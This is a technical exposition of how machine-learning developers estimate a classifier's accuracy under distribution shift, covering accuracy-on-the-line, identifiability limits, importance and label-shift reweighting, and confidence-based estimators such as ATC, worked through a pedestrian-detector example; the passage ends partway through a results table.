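Miller and colleagues had obtained a slightly lower value, 0.984, for the satellite images. They also tested models that decide whether a patch of a tissue slide contains tumour, and found that those with 95% source accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on this task. The spread remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. They attribute the shift largely to differences in how hospitals stain and photograph tissue, and such differences are routine.

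A simple calculation in their paper indicates when to expect a line. Let the two classes be equally common, and let the inputs of class $y = \pm 1$ form a round Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions with centre $y\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ then has $\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) = \theta^\top\mu/(\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert)$. Suppose the shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

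$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and all classifiers lie near a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The calculation also assumes that the clouds keep their shape. In the pixel-noise experiment, Miller and colleagues raised the $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.93 by giving the noise the same pixel correlations as the pictures.

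The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. A shortcut violates this condition, because the models rely on the background and the shift changes it. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) derives the line from a different assumption, that a less accurate model is seldom right where a more accurate one is wrong. The two pedestrian models violate that assumption too. If their errors are independent, the shape model is right and the background model is wrong on about 29% of the foggy patches.

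### What it takes to use the line

To predict target accuracy from a validation score, developers need to know $a$ and $b$ and whether the line holds. Baek and colleagues point out that checking this takes labelled target data. A car maker with enough labels from the foggy city could measure its current model's accuracy there directly. The line would be more useful for later models, because the company could predict their accuracy in fog from their validation scores alone. It would apply only to the conditions in which the labelled data was collected, so a line for fog would not give $a$ and $b$ for snow.

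Later models may also deviate from the line. Miller and colleagues found that wildlife classifiers first trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, followed a different line from classifiers trained only on wildlife images. On the satellite images, the same kind of pretraining did not change the line. A company that switches to a new pretrained network would therefore need fresh labels to check whether the old line still holds.

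Baek and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ without target labels by measuring how often pairs of networks agree, but their method also depends on the pattern holding.

### When the relation reverses

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can turn the rising line into a falling one. If an annotator marks some empty patches as pedestrians, no real sign of a pedestrian can explain those labels. A model that fits every training example therefore has to memorise them using nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. This may do little harm in the source, but when the nuisance features shift in the target, the model's answers shift with them.

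For a linear model, they prove a lower bound on the damage. Suppose the model uses $m$ nuisance features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. The probability that the shift reverses a correct positive answer is at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ now measures how strongly the shift pushes against the model's weights, $\sigma$ is the spread of the shift, and $C$ is the model's largest positive score, which must not exceed $\tau\gamma m$. If the weights are equal, $C/m$ is negligible and $\gamma$ is half of $\sigma$, the bound is 71% for 10 nuisance features and 99% for 40. More training data can make things worse, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In simulations with label noise, larger datasets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy.

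Sanyal and colleagues then trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut to the label. With a label noise rate of 0.5, networks that fitted the training data perfectly showed the falling line. Without noise, the line rose despite the shortcut. It also rose, less clearly, when the networks did not fully fit the noisy labels. A noise rate of 0.5 is far higher than a car maker would accept from paid annotators, and on coloured digits low noise rates left the relation positive. The experiments show that a reversal is possible, but not that it is likely in a carefully labelled dataset.

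Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift in the data reveals whether a model relies on shortcuts. They prove that a strong rising line between models' accuracy on the original data and on the shifted data should not appear under those conditions. Most popular benchmarks show such a line. On this reading, the line is common in the literature partly because the benchmarks contain few harmful changes in shortcuts, and a deployment may contain more.

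The other paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), finds reversals within the benchmarks themselves. The researchers trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target cases each got right. They then searched for subsets on which models with higher source accuracy did worse, and tested each subset on models not used in the search. In chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. Models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest clearly reversed subset held only 6% of the target images.

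Because the search is designed to find reversals, finding one does not show how often a developer would encounter one by chance. But random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified cases still showed a weak positive correlation, so neither sampling nor difficult images alone explain the result. The search also needs target labels, so the developers of the pedestrian model could not use it on their unlabelled foggy footage to find out which pedestrians their best-scoring model misses.

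Shortcuts can remain a problem even when unlabelled target data are available. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compared methods that predict target accuracy without target labels, found that current methods fail when the target consists of subgroups with a strong spurious correlation. When the benchmark divided the PACS dataset by object class, which creates subgroups without such a correlation, five of the methods ranked accuracies reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

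## Why unlabelled data alone do not determine the error

The target error depends on the relation between image and label in the foggy city, and different relations can produce the same footage. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data, combined with the assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. Without an assumption about the shift, the target error is not identifiable.

### Two errors from the same footage

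A simple pedestrian detector illustrates this. Its signal $x$ is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, the label $y$ is 1 when a pedestrian is present, and the model predicts $y = x$. In the source, half of the patches contain a pedestrian. The signal fires on 90% of those patches and on 30% of the empty ones, so 1,000 source patches divide as follows.

| | Pedestrian | Empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
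| Signal fires | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Signal silent | 50 | 350 | 400 |

The model makes 50 misses and 150 false alarms, an error of 20%. In the new conditions, the signal fires on 42% of patches instead of 60%, and none of the target patches are labelled.

Under covariate shift, a given signal means the same in both cities. When the signal fires, the model is wrong in 150 of 600 cases, or 25%. When it is silent, the model is wrong in 50 of 400, or 12.5%. The target error is therefore

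$$0.42 \times 25\% + 0.58 \times 12.5\% = 17.75\%.$$

Under label shift, pedestrians and empty patches look as they did before, so the signal still fires on 90% and 30% of them. Only the share of pedestrians, $q$, has changed. It must satisfy $0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.42$, which gives $q = 0.2$, and the target error is

$$0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 26\%.$$

The same footage is consistent with the error falling by 2.25 percentage points or rising by 6. More unlabelled footage would only make the 42% figure more precise. The two explanations imply different shares of patches with a pedestrian, 38.75% under covariate shift and 20% under label shift, and measuring that share requires labels.

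The error can also change while the footage stays the same, for example if a second city labels scooter riders differently. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) describes another case, in which the shift corrupts labels at random. If a two-class model has an error of 5% and the shift flips a random 10% of the labels, the error rises to 14%.

### The theorem and its proof

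Garg and colleagues consider the ideal case in which developers know the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the target input distribution $p_T(x)$ exactly. The developers do not know $p_T(y\mid x)$, but their assumptions about the shift limit it to a set of candidates. Garg and colleagues prove that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if this set has exactly one member.

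1. If one candidate remains, the developers know both $p_T(x)$ and $p_T(y\mid x)$ and can calculate the error of any classifier.
2. Now suppose that two candidates remain, $p$ and $p'$, and that they differ on a set of images with positive probability in the target. Both fit all the data, because neither alters $p_S(x,y)$ or $p_T(x)$.
3. Build a classifier $f$ that answers "no pedestrian" wherever $p$ gives a pedestrian a higher probability than $p'$ does, and "pedestrian" wherever $p$ gives a lower one. Its other answers don't matter.
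4. Wherever the candidates differ, $f$ is more likely to be wrong under $p$ than under $p'$. The gap between its two errors is therefore
$$\varepsilon_p(f)-\varepsilon_{p'}(f) = \int p_T(x)\,\big|p(1\mid x)-p'(1\mid x)\big|\,dx > 0.$$

The two cases have the same unlabelled data but different errors, so the data do not determine the error. With more than two classes, the argument still holds if $f$ predicts a class that is less probable under $p$ than under $p'$.

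In the example, a pedestrian is more likely under covariate shift than under label shift, both when the signal fires (75% against 43%) and when it does not (12.5% against 3.4%). The classifier from step 3 therefore always predicts "no pedestrian". Its error is 38.75% under covariate shift and 20% under label shift.

No estimation method therefore works for every kind of shift. A method estimates the error from the model, the source data and the target inputs. These are identical under the two explanations, so the method gives the same estimate for both and is wrong for at least one. In the example, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 21.9%, which is about 4.1 points off under either explanation.

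The theorem concerns arbitrary classifiers, and the error of a particular classifier can be easier to determine. Suppose a detector fires on 80% of pedestrians and 20% of empty patches, and the classes are equally common in the source. Its target error is 20% under both covariate shift and label shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate their result with two bell curves, one for each class. Because of a sign error in their algebra, they state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, but when the classes are equally common, a boundary halfway between the curves gives the same error under both. The theorem does not depend on this example.

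An assumption about the model can also replace one about the shift. For example, if the model is calibrated on the target, unlabelled data are enough to determine its accuracy, even though many relations $p_T(y\mid x)$ remain possible. Garg and colleagues' estimator, average thresholded confidence, also relies on an assumption about the model's confidence.

### The impossibility theorems of 2010

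Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had used the same kind of argument for a different task, finding a good classifier for the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. In one of their constructions, the inputs are points on a fine grid. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points, labelled either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point occurs in both distributions, so no point can have different labels in the two. Any classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

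Estimating the error is also impossible here. A classifier that always answers 0 makes no mistakes on the source data, but its target error is either 0% or 100%, and the unlabelled data do not determine which.

Ben-David and colleagues examined three assumptions: covariate shift, similar input distributions, and the existence of one classifier, within the class under consideration, that has a low error in both source and target. Similar inputs and a shared good classifier are together enough for learning. Covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. If $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one classifier achieves, and $d$ is a distance between the input distributions, then

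$$|\varepsilon_T(f)-\varepsilon_S(f)| \le d + \lambda.$$

Developers can estimate $d$ from unlabelled images, but $\lambda$ depends on target labels. Error bounds based on disagreement between classifiers also need an assumption about those labels.

### Reweighting images under covariate shift

If $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same, the validation set from the clear city contains the right labels in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting each validation image in proportion to how much more common it is in the target:

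$$\hat\varepsilon_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_T(x_i)}{p_S(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{f(x_i)\neq y_i\}.$$

In the example, each patch on which the signal fires gets a weight of 0.42/0.60 = 0.7, and each of the others gets 0.58/0.40 = 1.45. The 150 false alarms then count as 105 errors and the 50 misses as 72.5, which gives 177.5 errors in 1,000, the 17.75% found above.

There is no known formula for the probability of a photograph, so in practice the ratio comes from a second classifier trained to tell source images from target images. If this classifier is trained on equally many of each and gives an image a probability $s$ of coming from the target, the image's weight is $s/(1-s)$.

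Images that are rare in the source make the estimate unstable. Suppose mist appears in 0.1% of source patches and 40% of target patches. Each misty patch then has a weight of 400, and the ten misty patches in a validation set of 10,000 supply 40% of the estimate. One more mistake among those ten raises the estimate by 4 percentage points. Capping the weights at 5 would prevent such jumps, but the misty patches would then supply about 0.5% of the estimate instead of 40%.

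No weight exists for images that never occur in the source. Suppose 30% of the target patches show dense fog, the clear city had none, and the model's reweighted error on the other 70% is 5%. The other 70% contribute 3.5 points to the total error, and the foggy patches can add anywhere from 0 to 30. The true error could therefore be anywhere between 3.5% and 33.5%, and a larger validation set does not narrow this range. Software that rescales the weights to average 1 would report 5%, which is the error on the patches without dense fog.

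One possible response is to compare a network's internal features instead of pixels. Garg and colleagues note that importance weighting remains valid for a summary $h(x)$ of the image under three conditions: $h(x)$ contains all the information needed to predict the label, the relation between $h(x)$ and the label stays the same, and every value of $h(x)$ in the target also occurs in the source. A foggy street and a clear one may well have similar features. But if the network gives a person in fog the same features as a bollard in clear weather, the relation has changed, and checking for overlap won't reveal it. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) criticises earlier theory for ignoring the information that such summaries lose.

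Even when the two distributions overlap fully, the guarantees can require too much data. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that the number of samples needed for domain adaptation can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. When the inputs are camera images, the number of possible inputs is enormous.

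### Reweighting classes under label shift

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class. The developers do not know how common each class is in the target, but they can recover this from the model's answers. In the confusion matrix $C$, the entry $C_{ji}$ is the share of class $i$ that receives answer $j$. Black box shift estimation, the method of Lipton and colleagues, uses the fact that $C$ stays the same because the appearance of each class has not changed.

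1. Estimate $C$ on labelled source data.
2. Record the share of each answer in the target, $\tilde q$.
3. Solve $\tilde q = Cq$ for the class frequencies $q$.

The target error is then $\sum_i q_i(1-C_{ii})$. In the example the equation is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.42\\0.58\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.3\\0.1&0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}q_1\\q_0\end{pmatrix},$$

with the solution $q_1 = 0.2$ and $q_0 = 0.8$. Pedestrian patches get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and empty ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The 50 misses count as 20 and the 150 false alarms as 240, which gives the 26%.

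The model may be inaccurate or badly calibrated, but it has to separate the classes, or $C$ has no inverse. With two classes, the solution divides by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, here 0.6. With 10,000 target patches, the random error in the 42% is about 0.5 percentage points, which becomes 0.8 points in the estimated share of pedestrians. If the rates were 35% and 30%, it would become about 10 points. If the rates were equal, a change in the share of pedestrians would not affect the signal. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) points out that in such cases a penalty can make an algorithm select one solution but cannot supply the missing information.

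The source must also contain every class that occurs in the target. If electric scooters form a new class, the developers know neither how common they are nor how the model responds to them. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) notes that the class frequencies are not identifiable in this case without further assumptions. Some methods assume that the classes are separable, but many common distributions, including the normal distribution, do not meet this condition.

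Unlabelled footage can disprove the assumption of label shift, but not that of covariate shift. Under label shift, the signal in the example must fire on between 30% and 90% of target patches, whatever the share of pedestrians. If it fired on 20%, the equation would give a share of −17%, so the assumption would have to be false. Images that could not occur in the source, such as those with dense fog, also rule out label shift, because it requires each class to look the same as before. But the correction uses only the model's answers, so it will usually return a plausible number even when the images show that the assumption is false.

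Lipton and colleagues base the choice of assumption on the direction of cause and effect. Label shift suits tasks where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and covariate shift suits tasks where the input causes the label. A pedestrian causes a pattern of pixels, which favours label shift, but fog and a dirty lens also affect the pixels.

### Several causes at once

If a smeared lens makes the simple detector miss more pedestrians, its signal looks the same as it would on a street with fewer pedestrians. Under all four explanations in the table below, the signal fires on 42% of patches.

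| What changed | Share of pedestrians | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | 38.75% | 81% | 17% | 17.75% |
| Share of pedestrians (label shift) | 20% | 90% | 30% | 26% |
| Share of pedestrians and lens | 30% | 70% | 30% | 30% |
| Lens | 50% | 54% | 30% | 38% |

If the lens were smeared and the population had not changed, the true error would be 38%, but importance weighting would still estimate it at 17.75% and the label-shift correction at 26%, so developers would underestimate the error with either method.

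The error remains identifiable under some mixtures of shifts. If pedestrians become rarer at night and more common by day, but still look the same at each time, the developers can apply the label-shift correction to day and night separately. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that this works for known groups. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) covers the case where the developers do not know which features changed. It assumes that the labels and a few features shift together, while the distribution of the remaining features given those stays the same. The error is then identifiable if the remaining features differ enough between the classes. This cannot hold if more than half of the features are allowed to shift. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced the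 estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard approaches.

A faulty sensor and a changed population are harder to tell apart. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, from October 2026, studies this problem using a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening can fall because people listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It can also fall because a database fails to match users to their records and fills in zeros, which does not affect how likely they are to cancel.

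The researchers simulated each cause and both together, and compared two estimators against a baseline that assumes performance has not changed. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport treats it as a recording fault, pairing new records with similar old ones and carrying over the old labels. The table gives the average estimation error for the F1 score, which combines missed cancellations and false alarms on a scale from 0 to 1.

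| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator did well when its assumption was true. When both causes were present, assuming no change gave a better estimate than either estimator did.

The proposed remedy uses information from outside the model's inputs. System logs record which database matches failed, so the method reproduces the same failures in old, labelled records. It then reweights those records using only features that the fault did not affect, runs the model on them and scores its answers. Across twelve public datasets with missing values, the resulting accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. However,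 assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of the F1 score for a loan-default model with missing values.

The faults were simulated, and in the main experiments the method was given a correct list of them. It also assumes that the unaffected features capture the change in the population. In a twelve-week illustration, it missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of users who cancelled nearly doubled. A car maker could use the method by adding the smear to labelled clear-weather images and reweighting them by time of day. The car maker would need a separate sensor to measure the smear, and the method would still miss any change in how pedestrians behave in fog.

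### Are natural shifts benign?

The theorem covers every conceivable shift, but real shifts may be much milder, so it does not rule out a method that works on all the shifts a car will actually meet. Its proof also uses a classifier built to expose the difference, and nobody deploys such a classifier. The detector in the example was not built for that purpose, however. It gives the more probable answer for each signal in the source, and covariate shift and label shift are the standard assumptions in the field.

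Good results on benchmarks support the objection only for shifts that resemble those in the benchmarks. In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that the class frequencies stay the same. Their estimates came within 3 percentage points of the true error on average, but they tested the method on artificially corrupted photographs, which keep their original labels, so the assumption was true by construction. In the detector example, this assumption alone would leave any error between 8% and 92% possible. Their method narrows this range by also using the model's confidence.

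For a two-class model, importance weighting with the correct weights is wrong by at most $\delta$, the average difference, over target images, between the probability of a pedestrian in the target and in the source for the same image. If the shift in the example is label shift, $\delta$ is 18.75 points and the estimate is wrong by 8.25. To promise an estimate within one point from this bound, developers need grounds to believe that the shift is benign enough to keep $\delta$ to at most one point. The footage cannot provide those grounds, because it looks the same whether $\delta$ is zero or 18.75. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes a similar point about prediction sets, which are lists of classes meant to include the correct one: source data and target inputs do not determine how much slack such an assumption needs.

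Other methods make a weaker assumption than a specific type of shift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that some model does well on both the source and the target. It reweights the source data as little as possible until chosen statistics match the target, and reports 30–70% better error estimates than earlier methods on tabular data. In the detector example, matching the frequency of the signal gives the weights 0.7 and 1.45 again, and so the same error estimate of 17.75%. If the true shift is label shift, the best shared classifier has errors of 17.75% on the reweighted source and 26% on the target, so the theory guarantees only that the estimate is within their sum, 43.75 points, of the true error. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that no reweighting method can be expected to work if no model does well on both the source and the target.

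Natural shifts may well be benign enough for a given estimator, but this is an assumption about $p_T(y\mid x)$ that unlabelled data cannot confirm. Ben-David and colleagues argue that an expert in the application should be able to judge such an assumption. An engineer can say whether fog changes how pedestrians look, but would find it hard to judge whether the shift is "benign". A few target labels can test this assumption. Labelling about 400 randomly chosen patches gives an interval of roughly ±4 points for the error, just enough to tell an error of 17.75% from one of 26%.

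## Estimating error from the model's own confidence

The pedestrian model outputs a confidence for every foggy patch, labelled or not. Confidence often falls when images become harder, and several estimators convert that fall into an estimate of accuracy. They need only one trained model and very little computation. Most are not specified for a particular type of shift, but all rely on an assumption about how confidence relates to correctness in the target.

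### Three estimates from ten patches

Suppose the validation set consists of ten source patches, of which the model gets eight right, and the developers have ten unlabelled patches from the foggy city. (Real sets would contain thousands.)

| | Confidences | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Source | .99 .97 .95 .93 .90 .85 .80 .70 .60 .55 | 82.4% |
| Target | .96 .91 .84 .78 .72 .66 .64 .58 .52 .50 | 71.1% |

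Average confidence uses the mean confidence on the target as the estimate of accuracy. With $s(x)$ for the confidence on input $x$ and $m$ target inputs,

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{AC}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s(x_j) = 71.1\%.$$

Difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the measured source accuracy and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{\text{DoC}} = \text{acc}_S - (\bar s_S - \bar s_T) = 80\% - (82.4\% - 71.1\%) = 68.7\%.$$

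*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* gives the formula in this form. Garg and colleagues print it with a sign error, which would make the estimated error go down when confidence falls.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, counts patches instead of averaging their confidences:

1. On the source, choose a threshold $t$ such that the share of patches with confidence above $t$ equals the source accuracy.
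2. Keep the same threshold for the target.
3. The share of target patches with confidence above $t$ is the estimated accuracy.

A threshold of .65 leaves eight of the ten source patches above it, matching the source accuracy of 80%. Six of the ten target patches are above .65, so the estimated target accuracy is 60%. Any threshold between .60 and .70 would also match the source accuracy, but .61 gives an estimate of 70% and .69 gives 50%. Thousands of validation patches would fix the threshold much more precisely.

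ATC also works with scores other than confidence. Garg and colleagues obtained many of their best results with negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which uses the probabilities of all the classes. With two classes, negative entropy ranks the patches in the same order as confidence, so ATC gives the same estimate.

### What would make each estimate right

Let the gap $g$ be mean confidence minus accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence. In the example, the source gap $g_S$ is 2.4 percentage points. The target gap $g_T$ is unknown because it depends on the target accuracy. Average confidence overestimates target accuracy by $g_T$, and DoC overestimates it by $g_T - g_S$. Average confidence is exact if the model has no gap in the foggy city, and DoC is exact if the gap there is still 2.4 points.

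*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2024) states that DoC can improve on average confidence only if the gap grows in the same direction. In fact, DoC is more accurate than average confidence whenever the target gap has the same sign as the source gap and is more than half as large, which in the example means above 1.2 points.

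If the model is calibrated on the target, average confidence is correct on average. Kivimäki and colleagues prove this in a few lines, of which the core is

$$\mathbb{E}_T[s] = \int s\,p_T(s)\,ds = \int \Pr_T(\text{correct}\mid s)\,p_T(s)\,ds = \Pr_T(\text{correct}).$$

The middle step uses the definition of calibration to replace each confidence with the probability of being right. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the same identity to each predicted class separately. If confidence is calibrated among the patches that the model labels "pedestrian", the mean confidence on those patches estimates the fraction labelled correctly.

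Calibration also provides an interval for the accuracy of a batch. If each answer is right with probability $s(x_j)$, independently of the others, the variance of the accuracy is $\sum_j s(x_j)(1-s(x_j))/m^2$. For 500 patches with the same mix of confidences as the ten above, the 95% interval is about ±3.7 points. Kivimäki and colleagues simulated batches of 100 to 500 calibrated predictions, and intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The intervals would be too narrow for consecutive video frames, where answers are not independent, and they do not allow for miscalibration.

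ATC's estimate is instead right when there are as many correct answers below the threshold as wrong answers above it. In the example, if the model got two of the six patches above .65 wrong and two of the four below it right, its accuracy would be 60%, as estimated. The choice of threshold makes these two counts equal on the source, but they may differ on the target.

Calibration does not guarantee the balance. Suppose a model is calibrated in both cities, the threshold is .65, and fog lowers the confidence of a tenth of the patches from .95 to .60. True accuracy falls by 3.5 points, because those patches go from 95% right to 60% right. ATC's estimate falls by 10 points, because each patch that drops below the threshold counts as a full error. Kivimäki and colleagues found this bias in simulated data that were calibrated by construction. As they mixed in more cases from a harder distribution,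 on which accuracy was 83.8% instead of 89.7%, ATC increasingly underestimated accuracy, while average confidence still estimated it well. On real shifts the same bias may be useful, because networks often become overconfident there and exaggerating the fall in confidence can compensate.

All of these estimators are subject to the general limits of unlabelled data. A calibrated version of the simple detector from the previous section would report a confidence of 75% when its signal fires and 87.5% when it does not. Its average confidence on the target is 82.25%, which implies an error of 17.75%. This is correct under covariate shift. Under label shift the outputs are the same, so the estimate is still 17.75%, but the true error is 26%. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which reviews ways to monitor risk models whose labels arrive late, warns that a model may stay confident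 in answers that a change in $p(y\mid x)$ has made wrong.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks are often overconfident even on source data. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed in their 2017 work on calibration, corrects this by dividing every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The developers choose the $T$ that minimises the average of $-\log p_y$ over the labelled validation set, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class. A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence. With two classes and $T = 2$, a confidence of .95 becomes .81 and a confidence of .60 becomes .55. The temperature doesn't change which logit is largest, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same.

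With two classes, temperature scaling also has no effect on ATC. It keeps the patches in the same order of confidence, so the threshold moves with them and the same patches stay above it. With more classes, the order can change. An image with probabilities .60, .20 and .20 has a higher confidence than one with .50, .499 and .001, but at $T = 2$ its confidence is lower, at .46 compared with .49.

Because the temperature comes from source labels, it does not correct any extra overconfidence in fog. Results differ on whether temperature scaling improves error estimates. Garg and colleagues found that it reduced the error of most estimators on most datasets. On satellite images from new years and regions, the error of average confidence fell from 33.5 to 12.8 points. But on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs, the error of ATC with negative entropy rose from 2.6 to 4.9 points. Kivimäki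 and colleagues cite earlier work in which average confidence gave better estimates without temperature scaling, and they criticise both studies for not reporting the calibration error on the shifted data. In their own experiments, the error of confidence-based estimates often rose in proportion to the calibration error.

### The 2022 tests of ATC

Garg and colleagues kept each model fixed, ran it on many target datasets, and used the target labels only to score the estimates. The models were standard networks of the time, such as DenseNet-121 for photographs and DistilBERT for text. The table gives the mean absolute error of the estimates after temperature scaling, in percentage points and averaged over four training runs. ATC uses negative entropy here.

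| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Unseen subpopulations, four datasets | 21.6–29.9 | 21.2–29.3 | 6.6–18.3 |

The natural ImageNet shifts include new test sets that other researchers collected by a similar procedure. ATC's error of 0.80 points on these shifts about equals the sampling error from 2,000 labels when accuracy is near 85%, so ATC could replace a fair amount of labelling there.

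In the tests with unseen subpopulations, each target class contained subtypes that were absent from training. For example, a "dog" class might have some breeds in training and others in the test. ATC was still the most accurate method, but its estimates were off by 6.6 points on the easiest of the four datasets and by 18.3 on the hardest. When the target had the same subtypes as the source and differed only in other ways, the errors on these datasets were between 4.2 and 10.3 points. For the pedestrian model, people on electric scooters would be an unseen subpopulation if the training city had none.

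### When ATC is exact

Garg and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, ATC estimates error exactly in a version of the two-feature model of shape and background. In this version, the shape signal always has the right sign, but its strength varies evenly over a range. The classifier may rely on the background as long as it gives the shape some positive weight, and only how often the background agrees with the label may change in the target.

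To see why it works, suppose the strength of the shape signal ranges from 1 to 9, and the background adds 3 when it agrees with the label and subtracts 3 when it conflicts. The model is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence increases with the total's distance from zero.

- When the background agrees, the result is at least 4 and the model is always right.
- When the background conflicts, the model is wrong if the strength is below 3, which is the case in a quarter of these patches.

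With a threshold of 1 on the size of the result, the conflicting patches with a strength between 2 and 4 fall below it, and no agreeing patch does. These are a quarter of the conflicting patches. The model also misclassifies a quarter of them, though not the same quarter. If conflicts rise from 10% of patches to 50%, the true error and the share of patches below the threshold both rise from 2.5% to 12.5%. Average confidence and DoC fail in this model because its confidences are badly calibrated.

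The guarantee no longer holds if the range of the shape signal changes. Suppose fog removes the clearest outlines, so that strengths run only from 1 to 3.5. The model is then wrong on 80% of the conflicting patches, but only 60% of the conflicting patches are below the threshold. If half of all patches conflict, the true error is 40% and ATC's estimate is 30%. Garg and colleagues give a shrinking range as a case in which ATC overestimates accuracy, but this happens only if the range shrinks far enough. With strengths from 1 to 5, the true and estimated error on conflicting patches would both be 50%, so the estimate would still be right.

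### Calibrating for the target

A model can be calibrated on the source as a whole but miscalibrated in particular conditions. Suppose that 90% of the source patches with a confidence of .80 show daylight and 10% show dusk, and that the model is right on 84% of the daylight patches and 44% of the dusk ones. Overall it is right on 80%, which matches its confidence. If half of the target patches with that confidence show dusk, it is right on only 64% of them, even if $p(y\mid x)$ has not changed.

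Probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE) deals with this by reweighting the source data before calibrating on them. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*:

1. Compute importance weights for the source inputs with a classifier that tells source from target.
2. Fit a function $c$ on the weighted source data that converts the model's score into the probability that the label is positive.
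3. Apply $c$ to the scores of the target inputs.
4. For each target input, take the probability that the model's answer is right, and average these probabilities.

In the dusk example, each dusk patch gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each daylight patch gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, so the function converts a confidence of 80% into 64%. If the weights are correct, the accuracy estimate is off by no more than the remaining calibration error. PAPE assumes covariate shift and, like importance weighting, cannot estimate accuracy in dense fog if the source data contain none.

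Białek and colleagues tested it on US census data from 2015 to 2018, with tasks such as predicting a person's income bracket. They trained five types of model on the first year, calibrated on the second, and estimated performance on 36,675 batches of 2,000 people from the last two years. They measured estimation error in standard errors, the typical random variation in accuracy between batches of that size. Even an estimate equal to the true accuracy for the population would be off by about 0.8 standard errors on average, because the accuracy of each batch varies by chance.

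| Method | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.97 |
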